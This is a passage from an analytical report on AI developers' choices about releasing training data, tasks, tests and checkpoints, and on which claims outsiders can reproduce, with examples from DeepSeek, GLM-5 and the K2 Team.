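Competition is the most obvious reason for keeping training data private. DeepSeek argues that work on data and environments now yields much larger gains than new post-training algorithms. A rival can implement a published loss function quickly but may need months to build and repair a large set of environments. By DeepSeek's own account, then, publishing its tasks would help rivals much more than publishing its algorithms does.

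This also helps to explain why developers are so open about infrastructure. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports, for example, that a new arrangement raised the number of containers one machine could run before performance suffered from about 1,000 to more than 2,500. Only a few organisations have enough machines and tasks to benefit, and the figure does not show what the agents in those containers were learning. Publishing such details may also help developers recruit engineers.

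Privacy and copyright are stronger reasons for withholding training data. Some of DeepSeek's coding tasks come from sessions with partners, whose code it may have no right to publish. MiniMax takes software tasks from repositories with permissive licences, but it also trains its models' role-play abilities on feedback from users of its products. Removing names from such records is difficult, especially when an example includes a whole repository or a long conversation.

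These concerns apply to only some of the data. The K2 Team released 21.6 TB of training data, including web text, under licences that allow reuse. A developer could publish tasks built from public repositories and withhold those built from customers' code.

Developers also have reason to keep their tests private, because other models can train on a public test and agents can look up its solutions, as the K2 Team's audit found. This is a good reason for DeepSeek to withhold its 30 internal coding tasks, but a weaker reason to withhold training tasks, which don't need to stay unseen.

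Tasks that teach a model to attack software carry the greatest risk of misuse, because someone could use them to train a more dangerous model or remove a safeguard. But DeepSeek has already released the weights of a model with these skills, so withholding the tasks does not keep anyone from using the skills and only makes it harder to build another such model. The risk of misuse does not explain why a developer would withhold the size of its task collection, its reward weights or the number of GPU-hours it used.

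### The case for release

One argument for release is that developers already benefit from one another's disclosures. DeepSeek credited earlier work, including *Kimi K2.5*, when it made its RL asynchronous. The GLM-5 Team took its sparse attention from DeepSeek and its correction for the mismatch between sampler and trainer from IcePop, a published method. Similar disclosures about data could keep groups from repeating the same failed experiments.

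Another argument for disclosure is that some questions cannot be answered without it. Suppose an agent scores 90% on a public benchmark. To find out whether it trained on the test problems, someone has to search the training data. Testing it on new problems helps, but a lower score may mean only that the new problems are harder, as with OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench.

Releasing intermediate checkpoints also lets outsiders compare how a skill developed in a small and a larger model, or in a dense and a mixture-of-experts model, without paying for the pre-training. *K2-Horizon* supports these comparisons with four models trained on the same 22-trillion-token collection, two pairs of which received identical batches of data.

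The main drawback of full release is that competitors benefit from data the developer paid for, so it is unsurprising that the most complete release in the table comes from a university. But developers could publish several of the missing items with little effort and without exposing any customer's code. These include the names of outside teachers, the number of tasks of each type, the share that each filter removed and the constants in the reward. A developer could also let an independent tester search its private data for benchmark problems and publish only the result.

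### What outsiders can reproduce

The GLM-5 Team used DeepSeek Sparse Attention in an attempt to reproduce another developer's method. In ordinary attention, each token can attend to every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long contexts. In DeepSeek's version, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones.

The GLM-5 Team added this attention mechanism to its model after mid-training. It trained the model for 1,000 steps to warm up the mechanism, then on another 20 billion tokens, compared with the 943.7 billion DeepSeek used for its own conversion. On tests with 128,000 tokens of context, the converted GLM model scored 86.0 on SQuAD, up from 79.7 with the original attention, and 63.0 on HotpotQA, down from 66.3. After fine-tuning both versions on the same data, the team found no difference in their training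 loss or benchmark results.

*GLM-5* reports that some fast programs for picking the highest-scoring tokens did not always make the same choice when run twice on the same input. With these programs, the model's performance collapsed after a few RL steps. Training became stable when the team switched to a slightly slower program that always gives the same result. The report names the program, so other groups can avoid the problem.

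This attempt succeeded because the method was well documented and the team could test each version against its own original model. It did not need DeepSeek's training data, but reproducing an agent's skills would require the agent's training data, which is unavailable for the four commercial models in the table.

For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the published material allows some checks and not others:

| Question | What an outsider can do |
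|---|---|
| Does it score 74.2% on DeepSWE? | Run the weights in mini-SWE with the published settings |
| Does it work in other harnesses? | Repeat the eight-way comparison or add new harnesses |
| Does the length penalty work? | Try the formula on another model with new constants |
| Did the new tasks cause the improvement? | Nothing conclusive, without the tasks |
| Did benchmark problems enter the training data? | Test it on new problems and look for a drop |
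| Which outside models, if any, wrote its demonstrations? | Look for traces in its output, which are weak evidence |

The first check is easier for the later model than it was for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek tested V4's coding in a private harness. An outsider could imitate its simple design, but if the scores differed, they could not tell whether the imitation was the cause. For the later model, DeepSeek published its own harness and also tested the model in several from other developers. It lists the temperature, context length, 500-step limit and number of attempts per task.

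Rerunning a test does not always resolve doubts about a score. RadixArk and the K2 Team, for example, got different scores for Qwen3.8-27B. When the weights and the benchmark are public, someone can at least change one setting at a time until they find the cause of the difference.

Other claims have no public test. DeepSeek writes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can complete more than 95% of real-world tasks, but it does not say which tasks it counted or who judged them. In the same report, the model scores 54.8% on AutomationBench and 31.8% on Agents' Last Exam, two benchmarks of professional work. The 95% may refer to easier everyday requests, but readers cannot confirm this.

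DeepSeek surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers about the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of these, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model, and another 39% leaned towards yes. Their opinions are useful because they had used the model in their daily work, but they also worked for the company that made it, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey under the same conditions.

The GLM-5 Team did more to support its private tests. On its internal benchmark of websites and apps, an agent opens each finished project, clicks through it and decides whether it meets the requirements. Human experts judged 130 of the same requirements and agreed with the agent on 94%, with a standard error of about 2 points. This is good evidence that the agent is usually right about individual requirements, though most of the disagreements were about visual quality, where it is less dependable. The comparison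 does not show that the tasks are representative of what developers build.

Even the K2 Team's release leaves out the agent trajectories. All 21.6 TB of the published data is for pre-training, and the trajectories belong to later stages. The team writes that this later data "can be regenerated with the released pipelines", but the new data would be similar, not identical, because the teacher models' outputs are partly random and the web pages they use may have changed. Searching the new data for leaked benchmark problems would therefore not show whether the original contained any. OpenThoughts-Agent publishes its roughly 100,000 trajectories, but its models are much smaller.

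The K2 Team's release still lets outsiders test how much the RL specialists contributed. They could start from the released mid-training checkpoint and apply the final SFT without any RL. Because the SFT data would be new, a fair test would also require fine-tuning the merged model again on the same data. On the largest model, each of these runs would repeat a stage that took the K2 Team 8.6 days. Starting with the versions with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters would take less compute.
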